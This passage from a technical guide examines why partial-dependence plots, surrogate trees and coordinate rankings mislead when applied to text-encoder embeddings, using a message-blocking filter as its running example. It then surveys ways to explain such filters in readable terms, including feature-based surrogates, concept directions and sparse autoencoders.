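The figures for trees assume that e1 and e2 are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. A tree can cut only parallel to the axes, and the line between blocked and allowed messages now runs diagonally, so the tree approximates it with a staircase. A tree with four leaves agrees with the filter on 87.5% of messages, and each further step improves agreement by less. An analyst who compared the two trees would conclude that the second filter was far more complicated than the first, although they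 are the same filter.

Rotating the embedding coordinates preserves a linear surrogate's fidelity, because a weighted sum of the old coordinates can be rewritten as a weighted sum of the new ones. With 768 coordinates, however, a rotation can replace one non-zero weight with 768, and a penalty on the number of non-zero weights would then count the same function as much more complex.

Interactions also depend on the axes. The score e1² involves only one coordinate, so it has no interaction. In the new coordinates, the same score is u1²/2 + u2²/2 + u1u2, where u1u2 is an interaction term. If e1 and e2 are independent with a standard normal distribution, H² for the two coordinates rises from 0 to 0.5.

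### How much freedom real encoders have

The example holds more generally. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves that, in a model that passes embeddings to a prediction layer, rotating the embedding coordinates and adjusting that layer to match leaves every prediction unchanged. Engineers also use this freedom. *QuaRot* (2024) describes how to rotate the numbers that pass between a language model's blocks, without changing its output, so that each number can be stored in four bits.

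If the embeddings are rotated, a classifier that begins by forming weighted sums of its inputs, such as a logistic regression or an ordinary neural network, can produce the same outputs with adjusted weights. A random forest compares single coordinates with thresholds, so the way it works depends on the axes. If the messaging service had trained a forest on the embeddings, a curve for coordinate 407 would at least describe something the forest uses directly, though what the coordinate stands for would be just as unclear.

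Training doesn't produce the same axes every time either. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small 12-layer language models that differed only in their random starting point. In their middle layers, two of these models represented the same concepts along directions about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions would be. Oskin also built 13 different fixed rotations into such models over 25 training runs, and the models reached the same quality with every rotation. If the messaging service retrains its encoder, an old report about coordinate 407 probably won't apply to the new coordinate 407.

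Some embeddings can be rescaled too. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear models of the kind used to recommend films, which multiply a user's embedding by an item's. Under one common training objective, an engineer can double a coordinate in every user's embedding and halve it in every item's without changing any prediction. This can change cosine similarity, which compares embeddings by the angle between them. In the paper's extreme case, one permitted choice of scales makes every item similar only to itself.

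Rescaling does less harm to PD plots and trees. If a coordinate doubles and its weight halves, the PD curve is half as steep but twice as wide, so it rises by the same amount, and a tree's threshold on that coordinate doubles. Raw linear coefficients do change, as with any change of units.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026), a reply to Steck and colleagues, shows that the freedom to rescale disappears when the training objective forces every embedding to have a length of 1, as it does for many text and image encoders. The axes can still be rotated, because rotation doesn't change lengths. Bouhsine considers it an advantage of unit-length embeddings that no direction is privileged in advance.

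*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends that analysts rely on quantities that such changes of coordinates don't affect. In the table above, rotation changes the PD slopes, importance rankings and tree sizes, but not the score of a message or the fidelity of a linear surrogate.

### How thinly an effect can spread

With two coordinates, the rotation splits a slope of 1 into two slopes of 0.71. With 768, the effect can become almost invisible. If the score depends on a unit-length direction that weights every coordinate equally, each PD curve has a slope of 1/√768, or about 0.036.

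Suppose also that the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Moving the embedding along the direction from its 5th to its 95th percentile raises the log-odds by 3.3, enough to raise a message's chance of being blocked from 16% to 84%. Moving a single coordinate over the same percentile range raises the log-odds by 0.12. Liu and Yang's program would have ignored a step that small. A tree with one split, on any coordinate, would match the sign of the score 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

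The 768 curves together still contain the effect, because their slopes give the direction. But analysts normally look only at the few highest-ranked inputs. Here, ten coordinates would account for 1.3% of the variance, and sampling error would determine their ranking.

Rotating the axes can make some coordinates easier to interpret only by making others harder to interpret, at least by the measure used in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017). This measure scores a coordinate as interpretable if words with similar embeddings also have similar values on it, and the average score over all the coordinates stays the same under any rotation.

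Real coordinates also carry overlapping information, which creates the opposite problem: a short surrogate can work too well. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that two text encoders, gte-Qwen2 and SFR-2, lost very little performance on classification tasks when cut to eight coordinates, 0.2% of the total. An older encoder, E5-large, dropped by about 13 points when cut to 128 coordinates, so the overlap varies a lot between encoders.

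If eight coordinates are enough to classify texts, they are probably enough to imitate many classifiers that use thousands. A surrogate that uses only eight coordinates could therefore have high fidelity even if f gives those eight no special role. The same problem arose with the links and the exclamation marks, but here the analyst can't tell by looking at coordinates 3 and 900 that they measure much the same thing.

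### Networks that favour particular axes

Embedding coordinates are not entirely arbitrary, because some parts of a network treat its axes or directions unequally. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of LayerNorm, a standard transformer operation that subtracts the mean of the coordinates and so singles out the direction in which they all increase equally.

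The most striking evidence that the axes are not interchangeable comes from outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with extreme values that have a large effect on a model's performance. *BERT Busters* (2021) reported them in six models of the BERT family, then widely used text encoders, and in four other transformers. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues confirmed in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022) that disabling 48 of BERT-base's 110 million parameters lowered its performance by nearly 30% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

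Outlier dimensions also occur outside the BERT family. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) found them in the last layer of many modern language models. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) reports that extreme values in image encoders tend to fall on the same coordinates across images.

A likely cause of the outliers is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so works along the existing axes. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), a version of Adam that adjusts the steps along rotated axes almost eliminated the outliers. *S2D* (2026) cites evidence that removing outliers in this way doesn't reduce performance. This is consistent with the BERT result, because a network can come to depend on a coordinate during training that a differently trained network wouldn't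 need.

Outliers are only a few of the coordinates. To study the rest, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models from six families in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. For each coordinate of another model, they found the best-matching coordinate in the model under study and measured how well the two correlated on new sentences. They then rotated the axes of the model under study at random and repeated the measurement. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would not change the correlations.

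Rotating the axes lowered the correlations slightly. With Pythia-160M as the reference model, the average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25, with a drop in all 12 pairs of models. Correlations with brain scans of people reading the same sentences fell similarly, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. Correlations with linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, fell by 0.018 to 0.054 on average. But the best-matching rotation de Varda and colleagues found gave higher correlations than the original axes for every model and every kind of comparison, usually by a wide margin.

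They call the axes "partially canonical". In these language models, a coordinate is slightly more useful to examine than a random direction, but much less useful than a well-chosen one. They note that earlier work found the original axes of convolutional vision networks much closer to the best directions, so coordinates may be more useful for some image systems. They studied the models' internal layers, not the output of text encoders, which could behave differently.

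Even a favoured axis can be hard to interpret. Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of the outliers correlates with how often words occur in the training data, and the 2025 study of language models traced the outliers to a tendency to predict common words. An analyst of the messaging filter might find a steep, reproducible curve for such a coordinate and spend a week investigating it before learning that it measures the use of common words. Outliers can also distort other analyses. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) describes how a few large coordinates can dominate the cosine similarity between two texts.

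An analyst can check with little effort whether the axes matter in a particular system by rotating the reference embeddings at random, repeating the analysis on the new coordinates, and rotating each altered row back before querying the classifier. If the partial-dependence curves are as tall and the surrogate trees as short as they were on the original axes, nothing in the original result was specific to those axes.

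### Embeddings that no message produces

To draw a curve for one coordinate, the analyst changes that coordinate and keeps the other 767 fixed. This is the kind of extrapolation that correlated inputs cause, but it is harder to see here. A twelve-character message with 20 links is obviously impossible, but nobody can tell by looking at 768 numbers whether some message would produce them.

The main argument for tolerating extrapolation, that spammers can send strange messages, is also weaker here. Spammers control only the message, which the encoder turns into an embedding, so the classifier's response to an altered embedding matters only if some message would produce an embedding close to it.

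Suppose an encoder produces 768-dimensional embeddings of length 1. If 767 coordinates stay fixed, every grid value for the remaining one, except its original value and the negative of that value, gives an embedding that the encoder cannot output. For most coordinates the error in length is small, because a typical coordinate is only about 0.036 in size. Changing one from 0 to 0.1 increases the embedding's length by 0.5%. But setting an outlier coordinate of 0.6 to 0 reduces the length to 0.8.

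The analyst can restore the length by dividing the altered embedding by 0.8, but this makes the other 767 coordinates 25% larger. The curve then shows the effect of changing all 768 coordinates at once, and the analyst should say so.

ALE makes smaller changes, but they may still be too large. Suppose the other coordinates together explain 99% of the variance of coordinate 1. Among messages that agree on all the others, the standard deviation of coordinate 1 is then only a tenth of its overall value. If coordinate 1 is normally distributed and the analyst uses 20 intervals with equal numbers of rows, even the narrowest interval is about 0.13 overall standard deviations wide. Moving a row from one edge of its interval to the other can therefore take it outside the range of real embeddings.

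### Genetic programs fitted to embeddings

Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025), in *From Embeddings to Equations*, applied almost every tool in this field to embedding coordinates. They took embeddings from three frozen encoders, meaning that they didn't train the encoders any further: ModernBERT for text, DINOv2 for images, and SigLIP for pairs of images and captions. They then looked for short formulas that classify the embeddings:

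1. Divide the coordinates into three to five groups, choosing for each group coordinates that help to predict the labels without repeating one another.
2. For each group, start with a population of random formulas built from coordinates, constants and the four operations of arithmetic.
3. Keep the formulas that predict best, recombine and mutate them, and repeat for up to 150 generations. This is genetic programming.
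4. Add up the formulas from the different groups to get a score for each class, and convert the scores to probabilities.
5. Run the whole search 30 times for each data set, and select the simplest program whose F1 on validation data is within one standard error of the best.

The table gives the results on test data.

| Data set | Encoder | Coordinates used by the selected program | Mean F1 over 30 runs | F1 of the selected program |
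|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | ModernBERT | 31 of 768 | 0.950 | 0.979 |
| 20 Newsgroups (topic) | ModernBERT | 113 of 768 | 0.776 | 0.810 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | DINOv2 | 17 of 1,024 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | DINOv2 | 76 of 1,024 | 0.973 | 0.991 |
| COCO (whether a caption fits an image) | SigLIP | 34 of 1,152 | 0.973 | 0.991 |

Khorshidi and colleagues call the programs surrogates but trained them on the data sets' own labels, and the study contains no other classifier for the programs to imitate. F1 therefore measures how accurately the programs classify, not their fidelity to a black box. An analyst who wanted to explain an existing classifier of ModernBERT embeddings would have to fit the programs to that classifier's outputs. If a service adopted one of the programs as its classifier, the formula would describe that classifier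 exactly, but not the encoder.

The small number of coordinates also doesn't show that DINOv2 stores a digit's identity in 17 places. If its coordinates overlap as much as those in gte-Qwen2, many other sets of 17 might work equally well. Comparing the coordinates chosen in different runs would be a good test. Khorshidi and colleagues ran the search 30 times, but their coordinate counts describe only the selected programs. Running the search on randomly rotated embeddings would also show whether the original axes have any advantage.

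Some of the programs are short enough to print. The score for the first MNIST class is

d618 + d303 − d12 × d901/(d618 + d303 − 1.73)

where d618 is coordinate 618. A reader can calculate with this formula but can't tell what shape of pen stroke it responds to. Even its arithmetic is misleading. All ten MNIST programs begin with d618 on its own, and the conversion to probabilities depends only on the differences between the ten scores, so this shared term cancels. Khorshidi and colleagues nevertheless rank d618 as the most important coordinate, because they measure importance by the size of contributions to the scores. The coordinate does still affect the result through the fractions.

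The published details contain errors that call for caution. Programs for 20 Newsgroups use coordinates 778 and 831, although ModernBERT's embeddings have only 768 coordinates. Programs for CIFAR-10 use coordinates as high as 1,043, although those embeddings have only 1,024. Khorshidi and colleagues state that they computed all their analyses, including the curves, from the printed programs.

The COCO scores are also inconsistent. The task has two equally common classes, and an F1 of 0.991 means that the program gets about 99.1% of each right. Whenever it classifies both a matching and a non-matching pair correctly, it gives the matching pair the higher probability, so its AUC should be at least 0.98, but the reported AUC is 0.933. At least one figure must be wrong or measure something else, and someone should reproduce the study before relying on its numbers.

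### What a reader learns from a curve over d112

Khorshidi and colleagues drew PD and ALE curves for the highest-ranked coordinates. In the sentiment program, the predicted probability falls steadily as d112 rises, by about 0.52 over the plotted range. In the newsgroup program, it rises with d112, by about 0.37. PD and ALE agree almost perfectly on both directions. For another coordinate, d687, the predicted probability rises in the sentiment program and falls in the newsgroup program as the coordinate increases.

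If the printed results are right, they show that the sentiment program responds strongly to d112 and in which direction, but not what in a film review would raise d112. An operator who sees a rising curve for the number of links knows what to change in a message and what to tell users, but would know neither from a rising curve for d112. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) calls it unlikely that one coordinate alone describes something like positive sentiment. Khorshidi and colleagues acknowledge that their programs explain decisions in terms of the embedding, and that linking coordinates to words or parts of an image takes further work.

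The opposite directions don't contradict each other, because the two programs predict different things. But they show why one curve isn't enough to name d112. Both programs use the same encoder, and someone who had seen only the sentiment results might have labelled d112 "negative tone" and then found it used as evidence for a newsgroup topic.

Comparing PD with ALE is also less informative than usual. For d700 in the newsgroup program, Khorshidi and colleagues measured how consistently each curve rises or falls, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.58 for PD and 0.16 for ALE. They suggest that correlation with other coordinates distorts the PD curve, but the curves can differ in shape only if there is also an interaction. That interaction may exist only because the plots show probabilities instead of scores. With named inputs, the analyst would next look for the input that interacts with d700,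 but here the search would only lead to another numbered coordinate.

### Uses for coordinate-level results

Compression is the clearest use, because it doesn't require knowing what a coordinate means. Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, shortened embeddings from five text encoders and stored each remaining number with fewer bits. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the average classification score was 89.51 for the full embeddings, 89.26 at 1/128 of the storage and 88.62 at 1/1,024. That encoder is trained to make its first coordinates useful on their own, but gte-Qwen2 also kept 99.5% of its classification score at 0.01% of the storage, after projection onto a few directions.

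Document retrieval scores fall much more. At 0.1% of the storage, gte-Qwen2 kept only 52.1% of its original score. The messaging service may need to store only a small set of coordinates if it uses its embeddings just to block messages, but if it also uses them to find similar messages, it should test that use separately.

Coordinates are also useful for monitoring. The service can record the mean and spread of each coordinate every week, and redraw a few PD curves on a fixed set of embeddings. A sudden shift in the means suggests that the encoder has changed or that users are sending different messages. If a curve on the fixed embeddings changes, the classifier has changed. Either change is worth investigating, but the filter may still make the same decisions, since a rotation moves every coordinate without changing any decision.

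Finally, an analyst can use a steep curve to decide what to examine next. Suppose the log-odds rise sharply with coordinate 407. The analyst first checks that the coordinate isn't just an outlier that tracks common words, then reads the 50 real messages with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest. If the school newsletters that the filter wrongly blocked are mostly at the high end, something they share with the other messages there may be the cause. The analyst can then edit that feature in the newsletters and see whether the filter lets them through.

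## How to explain an embedding-based system in readable terms

To explain the filter in terms of links, languages or requests for money, the analyst has to connect its outputs to things that people can recognise in the text. There are four ways to do this:

- describe each message with readable features and fit a surrogate to them
- plot the output along a meaningful direction in the embedding
- learn a set of sparse features from the embeddings and name them
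- treat whole blocks of coordinates as single inputs

Any of these methods can produce a convincing explanation that is wrong. The best check is to edit real messages, embed them again, and see whether the filter's output changes as the explanation predicts.

An outside auditor who can only submit messages can still describe and edit those messages. The other methods require access to the embeddings, and usually a way to send altered embeddings to the classifier.

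### Describing messages with readable features

The analyst sets the embedding aside and builds a separate description of each message:

1. List features that a moderator would recognise, such as the number of links, the language, and whether the message asks for money.
2. Measure every feature on every message in the reference data. A short program can count links, and a language model can answer questions such as "Does this message ask for money?"
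3. Query the filter on the same messages and record the log-odds.
4. Fit a readable surrogate from the features to the log-odds, and measure its fidelity on held-out messages.

For 10,000 messages, this takes 10,000 queries to the filter. Labelling usually costs more because asking 30 questions about each message requires 300,000 answers, although one prompt can contain several questions. The analyst should also label a few hundred messages by hand, since a feature that the language model labels badly will look less important than it is.

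In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) used this approach to explain models that score school writing. They trained six DeBERTa models, one for each combination of three writing tasks and two traits, Expression and Conventions. Each task had about 12,700 responses. They described each response with 61 features, such as sentence length, vocabulary and punctuation problems, and fitted four kinds of surrogate to DeBERTa's scores.

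| Surrogate | R² across the six models |
|---|---|
| Linear model on six averages of features, grouped by theory | 0.33–0.57 |
| Linear model on averages of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 |
| Linear model on at most eight statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 |
| Random forest on all 61 features | 0.81–0.95 |

Only the forest's figures come from held-out responses, so the comparison flatters the three linear models if anything.

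The 61 features evidently contain most of the information needed to predict DeBERTa's scores. But nobody can read a forest of 100 trees, each up to ten levels deep, so Hemenway and Wolfe used Shapley values to explain the forest. They didn't try a short tree or an additive model on the individual features, which would have shown how much fidelity a readable surrogate can keep.

Their feature list also shows that a readable name can mislead. One variable is named after average word frequency, but Hemenway and Wolfe point out that its values come from word length, not from how common the words are. The analyst should therefore publish each feature's definition along with its name.

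The same approach works for graphs. In *The Structure of Interdisciplinary Science*, Cunningham and Greene (2022) embedded 41,895 papers from a citation graph and clustered the embeddings into "roles". To find out what the roles meant, they counted how often each paper occupied each of 72 positions in small patterns of links, such as the end of a chain attached to a tightly linked group. They then trained random forests to predict a paper's role from these counts and drew ALE curves for the forests.

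For one embedding method, the curves suggested that papers in one role bridge two communities. Papers in that role also tended to have higher interdisciplinarity scores than other papers with a similar number of links. This description is much more useful than a cluster number, but Cunningham and Greene don't report how well the forests reproduced the roles. Shuffling the most important count lowered this forest's performance by only 0.022, perhaps because the counts overlap and the others could make up for the shuffled one. The published role sizes add up to 51,895 papers, exactly 10,000 more than the graph contains, so at least one number is probably a misprint.

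### Readable rules for language-model judges

Many content filters are themselves language models that judge text against written criteria. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, extracted rules from two of them, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. Their method doesn't need a list of features in advance:

1. For each text, a separate language model proposes concepts that support or oppose the filter's decision, such as "weapon-making request" and "video game context".
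2. LIME, the method for explaining single predictions mentioned earlier, finds the words that affected the decision.
3. Another model discards any concept that those words don't support.
4. The program merges similar concepts from different texts and writes rules of the form "harmful if X, despite Y".

Across seven data sets, the rules agreed with Granite Guardian on 71% to 98% of texts and with LlamaGuard on 57% to 97%. The highest figures come from data sets that contain almost entirely harmful requests, where a rule that labeled everything harmful might do nearly as well. On XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution, the rules agreed with Granite Guardian on 74% of texts and with LlamaGuard on 60%.

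Gajcin and colleagues also asked 18 people from their own organisation to predict a filter's decisions on ten prompts. Those who had seen the rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who had seen a decision tree based on single words. Random guessing would give about 50%. The study was small, but it suggests that rules in plain English don't necessarily help people predict what a filter will do.

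### The vocabulary gap

Suppose a short tree fitted to the readable features reaches an R² of 0.55. This could mean that the features leave out much of what the filter responds to, or that a short tree can't represent how the filter combines them. Testing two more surrogates on the same held-out messages can distinguish these cases.

| Surrogate | Features are inadequate | Tree is too simple |
|---|---|---|
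| Short tree on the readable features | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Random forest on the readable features | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Any accurate surrogate on the embedding | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the middle column, even a flexible model reproduces little of the variance from the readable features, while a surrogate trained on the embedding reproduces 90% of it. The filter must be using something that the features don't capture, which is the vocabulary gap. In the right-hand column, the features are nearly sufficient, so the analyst needs a larger tree or a different kind of surrogate. Hemenway and Wolfe's results look more like this second case, though they didn't fit a surrogate to DeBERTa's embeddings.

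The surrogate on the embedding serves only as a benchmark, so it doesn't have to be readable, but it does have to fit well. With 768 inputs and a few hundred messages, it may fit so badly that the gap seems to disappear.

To narrow the gap, the analyst can read the 50 messages whose log-odds the feature-based surrogate underestimates most, then the 50 it overestimates most, and look for what the messages in each set have in common. If the first 50 are mostly event invitations, the analyst can add "invites the reader to an event" as a feature, then refit the surrogate and test it on fresh messages. The analyst should report any remaining gap, because it shows how much of the filter's behaviour the surrogate doesn't explain.

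### Plotting along a direction

An analyst who can send embeddings to the classifier can draw a PD curve along any direction v, where v is a list of 768 weights whose squares add up to 1. The position of an embedding e along v is v·e, the sum of each coordinate times its weight. To draw the curve, the analyst replaces this position with a chosen value t in every message and leaves the rest of the embedding alone:

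PDv(t) = (1/n) × Σ f(ei − (v·ei)v + tv)

With two coordinates, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and e = (2, 1). The position of e along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2v from e leaves (0.8, −0.6), and then adding 3v gives (2.6, 1.8), whose position along v is 3.

Rotating the axes doesn't change the curve, provided that v is rotated with them. The curve also combines effects that are spread over many coordinates. In the earlier example of a score that weights all 768 coordinates equally, the slope is 0.036 along any one coordinate but 1 along the direction that gives them all equal weight.

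The analyst should keep t within the range of positions that real messages have. Even then, the altered embeddings may not correspond to any message, so an ALE version is safer:

1. Compute each message's position, ti = v·ei.
2. Divide the positions into intervals that hold equal numbers of messages, with edges z0 to zK.
3. For each message in interval k, query the classifier at ei + (zk − ti)v and at ei + (zk−1 − ti)v, and subtract the second output from the first.
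4. Average, accumulate and centre the differences as for an ordinary ALE curve.

A message at 0.12 in an interval from 0.10 to 0.15 moves up by 0.03 and down by 0.02, so it never leaves its interval. The whole curve takes two queries per message, and these need little compute because the service runs only the classifier, not the encoder.

#### Where the direction comes from

Brenning (2021), in *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models*, shows how to draw PD and ALE plots along transformed inputs without retraining the model. The transformed inputs can be principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. One model detected rock glaciers in the Andes from 46 inputs, 40 of which were measures of image texture, often strongly correlated. The leading components of these texture measures had clear meanings, such as overall striping, so a few curves could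 replace dozens.

Brenning could name the components because the inputs already had names. With an embedding, the analyst has to read the messages at both ends of each component and guess what it represents. The components are also computed without using the filter's output, so the main one may separate long messages from short ones and have little to do with blocking. Brenning also suggests a path from the centre of one cluster to the centre of another. The analyst could use such a path to go from ordinary messages to the wrongly blocked newsletters.

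To study a particular concept, the analyst can learn its direction from examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, did this for the internal layers of image classifiers. For the messaging filter, their method works like this:

1. Collect messages that show the concept, such as requests for money, and random messages for contrast. Kim and colleagues describe experiments with as few as 30 pictures of a concept.
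2. Embed both sets and train a linear classifier to tell them apart.
3. Take v perpendicular to the boundary between the sets, pointing towards the concept, and scale it to length 1.
4. For each blocked message, measure how the log-odds change for a tiny step along v. Kim and colleagues calculate this from the network's gradients, but an analyst with query access can approximate it by querying at e and at e + 0.01v.
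5. Report the share of blocked messages for which the log-odds rise. This is the TCAV score.

Even a random set of examples produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different contrast examples. They accept the concept only if the scores consistently differ from 0.5. This repetition is especially important when the filter's classifier is a logistic regression. The slope along v is then the same for every message, so any direction, even a meaningless one, gets a score of 0 or 1 unless its slope is exactly zero. The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect, which the PD or ALE curve shows.

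A direction can also include whatever tends to accompany the concept in the examples. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. They suggest this may relate to the ties or suits that CEOs wear. If most of the analyst's requests for money are in German, v will partly represent German. Using contrast messages with the same mix of languages and lengths as the requests reduces this problem.

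The best direction for detecting a concept isn't always the direction in which the concept moves an embedding. Suppose some background variation affects e1 and e2 equally, and a request for money adds 1 to e1 alone. The best detector is e1 − e2, which cancels the background variation, so v is (0.71, −0.71). But adding a request to a message moves its embedding along (1, 0). If the filter's score is e2, requests have no effect on it, yet the PD curve along v has a slope of −0.71.

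A safer method is to write each message with and without the request, embed both versions, and average the differences. The result is the direction in which the embedding moves, on average, when the request is added.

### Learning and naming sparse features

A direction learned from examples can only represent a concept that the analyst has thought of. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, can suggest others. It approximates each embedding as a sum of a few directions taken from a large learned dictionary:

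e ≈ b + z1d1 + z2d2 + … + zMdM

Here b is a constant, each dj is a direction, and zj is the strength of feature j in this message. All but a few of the strengths are zero. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the approximation as close as possible. Because a feature is active in only some messages, a person can read those messages and look for what they have in common. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained such dictionaries on embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts.

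Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, turned this into a procedure for finding what predicts an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. To explain the filter, the analyst uses its log-odds as the outcome:

1. Train a dictionary of about 1,000 features on the embeddings of the reference messages.
2. Fit a linear model from the features to the log-odds, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and keep, for example, the 20 features that remain.
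3. For each one, show a language model ten messages in which the feature is strongly active and ten in which it is weakly active, and ask what distinguishes them. Do this three times to get three candidate names.
4. Give each name, without the feature's values, to another language model, which labels 100 strongly active and 100 weakly active messages. Keep the name whose labels have the highest F1.

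The result is a new list of readable features, which the analyst can test in a surrogate like any other.

Movva and colleagues tried this on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. They labelled held-out texts using only the names, then tested whether each name still predicted the outcome. Of the 60 names, 45 predicted it significantly, compared with at most 24 for each of three other methods. The method took 18 minutes and cost $1.29 at January 2025 prices for the 114,000 speeches. One of the other methods, which has a language model label every training text for each candidate name, took 15 hours and cost $70 for only 20,000 speeches.

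#### How good a name has to be

Movva and colleagues also prove how much predictive power a feature can lose when a name replaces it. The outcome must lie between 0 and 1, so the analyst should use the probability of blocking here. Let S be the difference in average probability between messages where the feature is active and the rest. Precision is how often the feature is active when the name applies, and recall is how often the name applies when the feature is active. The same difference calculated from the name is at least S − ω, where

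ω = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of messages without the feature and without the name)

Suppose a feature is active in 5% of messages and S is 0.50. If its name has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8, ω is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, so the name separates the messages by at least 0.29. If the precision were 0.5, ω would be about 0.54 and the name might not separate them at all.

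These figures have to describe ordinary traffic, so a test with equal numbers of strongly and weakly active messages isn't enough. Suppose a name applies to 90% of messages in which the feature is active and 5% of the others. Its precision is 95% in a balanced test, but only 15% in real traffic if the feature is active in 1% of messages. The analyst should also test each name on a random sample of traffic.

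Other tests are tougher. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which the language model has to predict, from the name alone, which tokens (words or pieces of words) of a new text activate the feature. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an automated agent tests each name by writing new texts, including edge cases and texts designed to make the name fail. Testing can cost more than naming. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), generating descriptions of 540 features cost about $5, and scoring them cost about $45.

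#### What the names leave out

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that nameable features can miss much of a system's behaviour. Wedgwood et al. asked three language models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which response they preferred in each of 27,734 pairs, then tried to predict these choices from embeddings, using 32 features at a time.

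| Features | Names that passed the test, out of 32 | AUC for predicting the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features of the difference between the two responses | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Principal components of the same difference | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Features taken from a neural network trained to predict the choice | 0–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

The features that people could understand predicted the choices only modestly, and most of the features that predicted them well had no usable name. This difference depends only partly on whether the features could be named, because the neural network also received the prompt's embedding and could combine its inputs nonlinearly. The naming test was fairly lenient, because a name passed if it matched the feature significantly better than chance.

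The named features were still informative. One described responses that fulfil a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured these about four percentage points less than human judges did.

The dictionary may differ between training runs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features." An analyst can train several dictionaries from different random starting points and report only the features that recur.

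It's also worth checking whether the dictionary keeps the information that the classifier uses. The analyst rebuilds each embedding from its active features, sends it to the classifier, and compares the output with the output for the original embedding. If the R² between the two is only 0.7, the dictionary has lost much of what the classifier responds to, however well its features are named. To test a single feature j, the analyst subtracts z_j d_j from the embeddings in which it is active and queries the classifier again.

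*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) argues that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts and may be less effective for acting on known ones. An analyst who already suspects that the filter reacts to requests for money can therefore skip the autoencoder and label the data for that feature directly.

### Treating blocks of coordinates as groups

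Sometimes readers want to know which source of information matters. Suppose a later version of the filter also processes pictures, and its classifier receives 768 numbers for the text, 512 for the picture and five facts about the sender's account. Ranking all 1,285 inputs separately would be pointless, but readers can easily understand a ranking of the three groups.

In *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) measure a group's importance by shuffling all its columns together. Each message receives the complete picture embedding of another message, and the analyst records how much the model's error rises. To explain the filter itself, the analyst instead records the average absolute change in log-odds. Shuffling 10,000 messages five times takes 50,000 queries. Au and colleagues also shuffle everything except the group to measure how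 well the model does with that group alone.

Shuffling a block of embedding coordinates as a whole gives the same result even if the axes within the block are rotated. But this method works only when each block has a meaning of its own. Coordinates 1 to 100 of a text embedding are not a natural group, and rotating the whole embedding would mix them with the rest. Shuffling can also pair a picture of a cat with a message about an invoice, so it helps to swap pictures only between messages on similar topics.

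Importance doesn't show which pictures raise the log-odds. For this, Au and colleagues offer the combined features effect plot:

1. Take one message and copy its values for the whole group into every other message.
2. Query the model on all these altered messages and average the outputs. This gives the height of one point.
3. Place the point horizontally according to a summary of the group's values for that message.
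4. Repeat for every message, which gives a cloud of points.

Au and colleagues summarize the inputs with a weighted sum of a few of them, choosing the weights based on their relation to the outcome. For a picture embedding, a readable label works better, such as the amount of text in the picture. Every embedding block the classifier receives comes from a real picture, which is a big advantage. However, 1,000 messages require a million queries, so the analyst may have to average over a small sample.

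Au and colleagues ran simulations to compare this plot with curves along ordinary principal components. In one simulation, almost half of the 100 component curves sloped the wrong way. This matters less than the choice of inputs, since a principal component can point in either direction. Similar components gave the most weight to inputs that were highly correlated with one another, instead of those with the most influence on the outcome.

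### Editing the text and embedding it again

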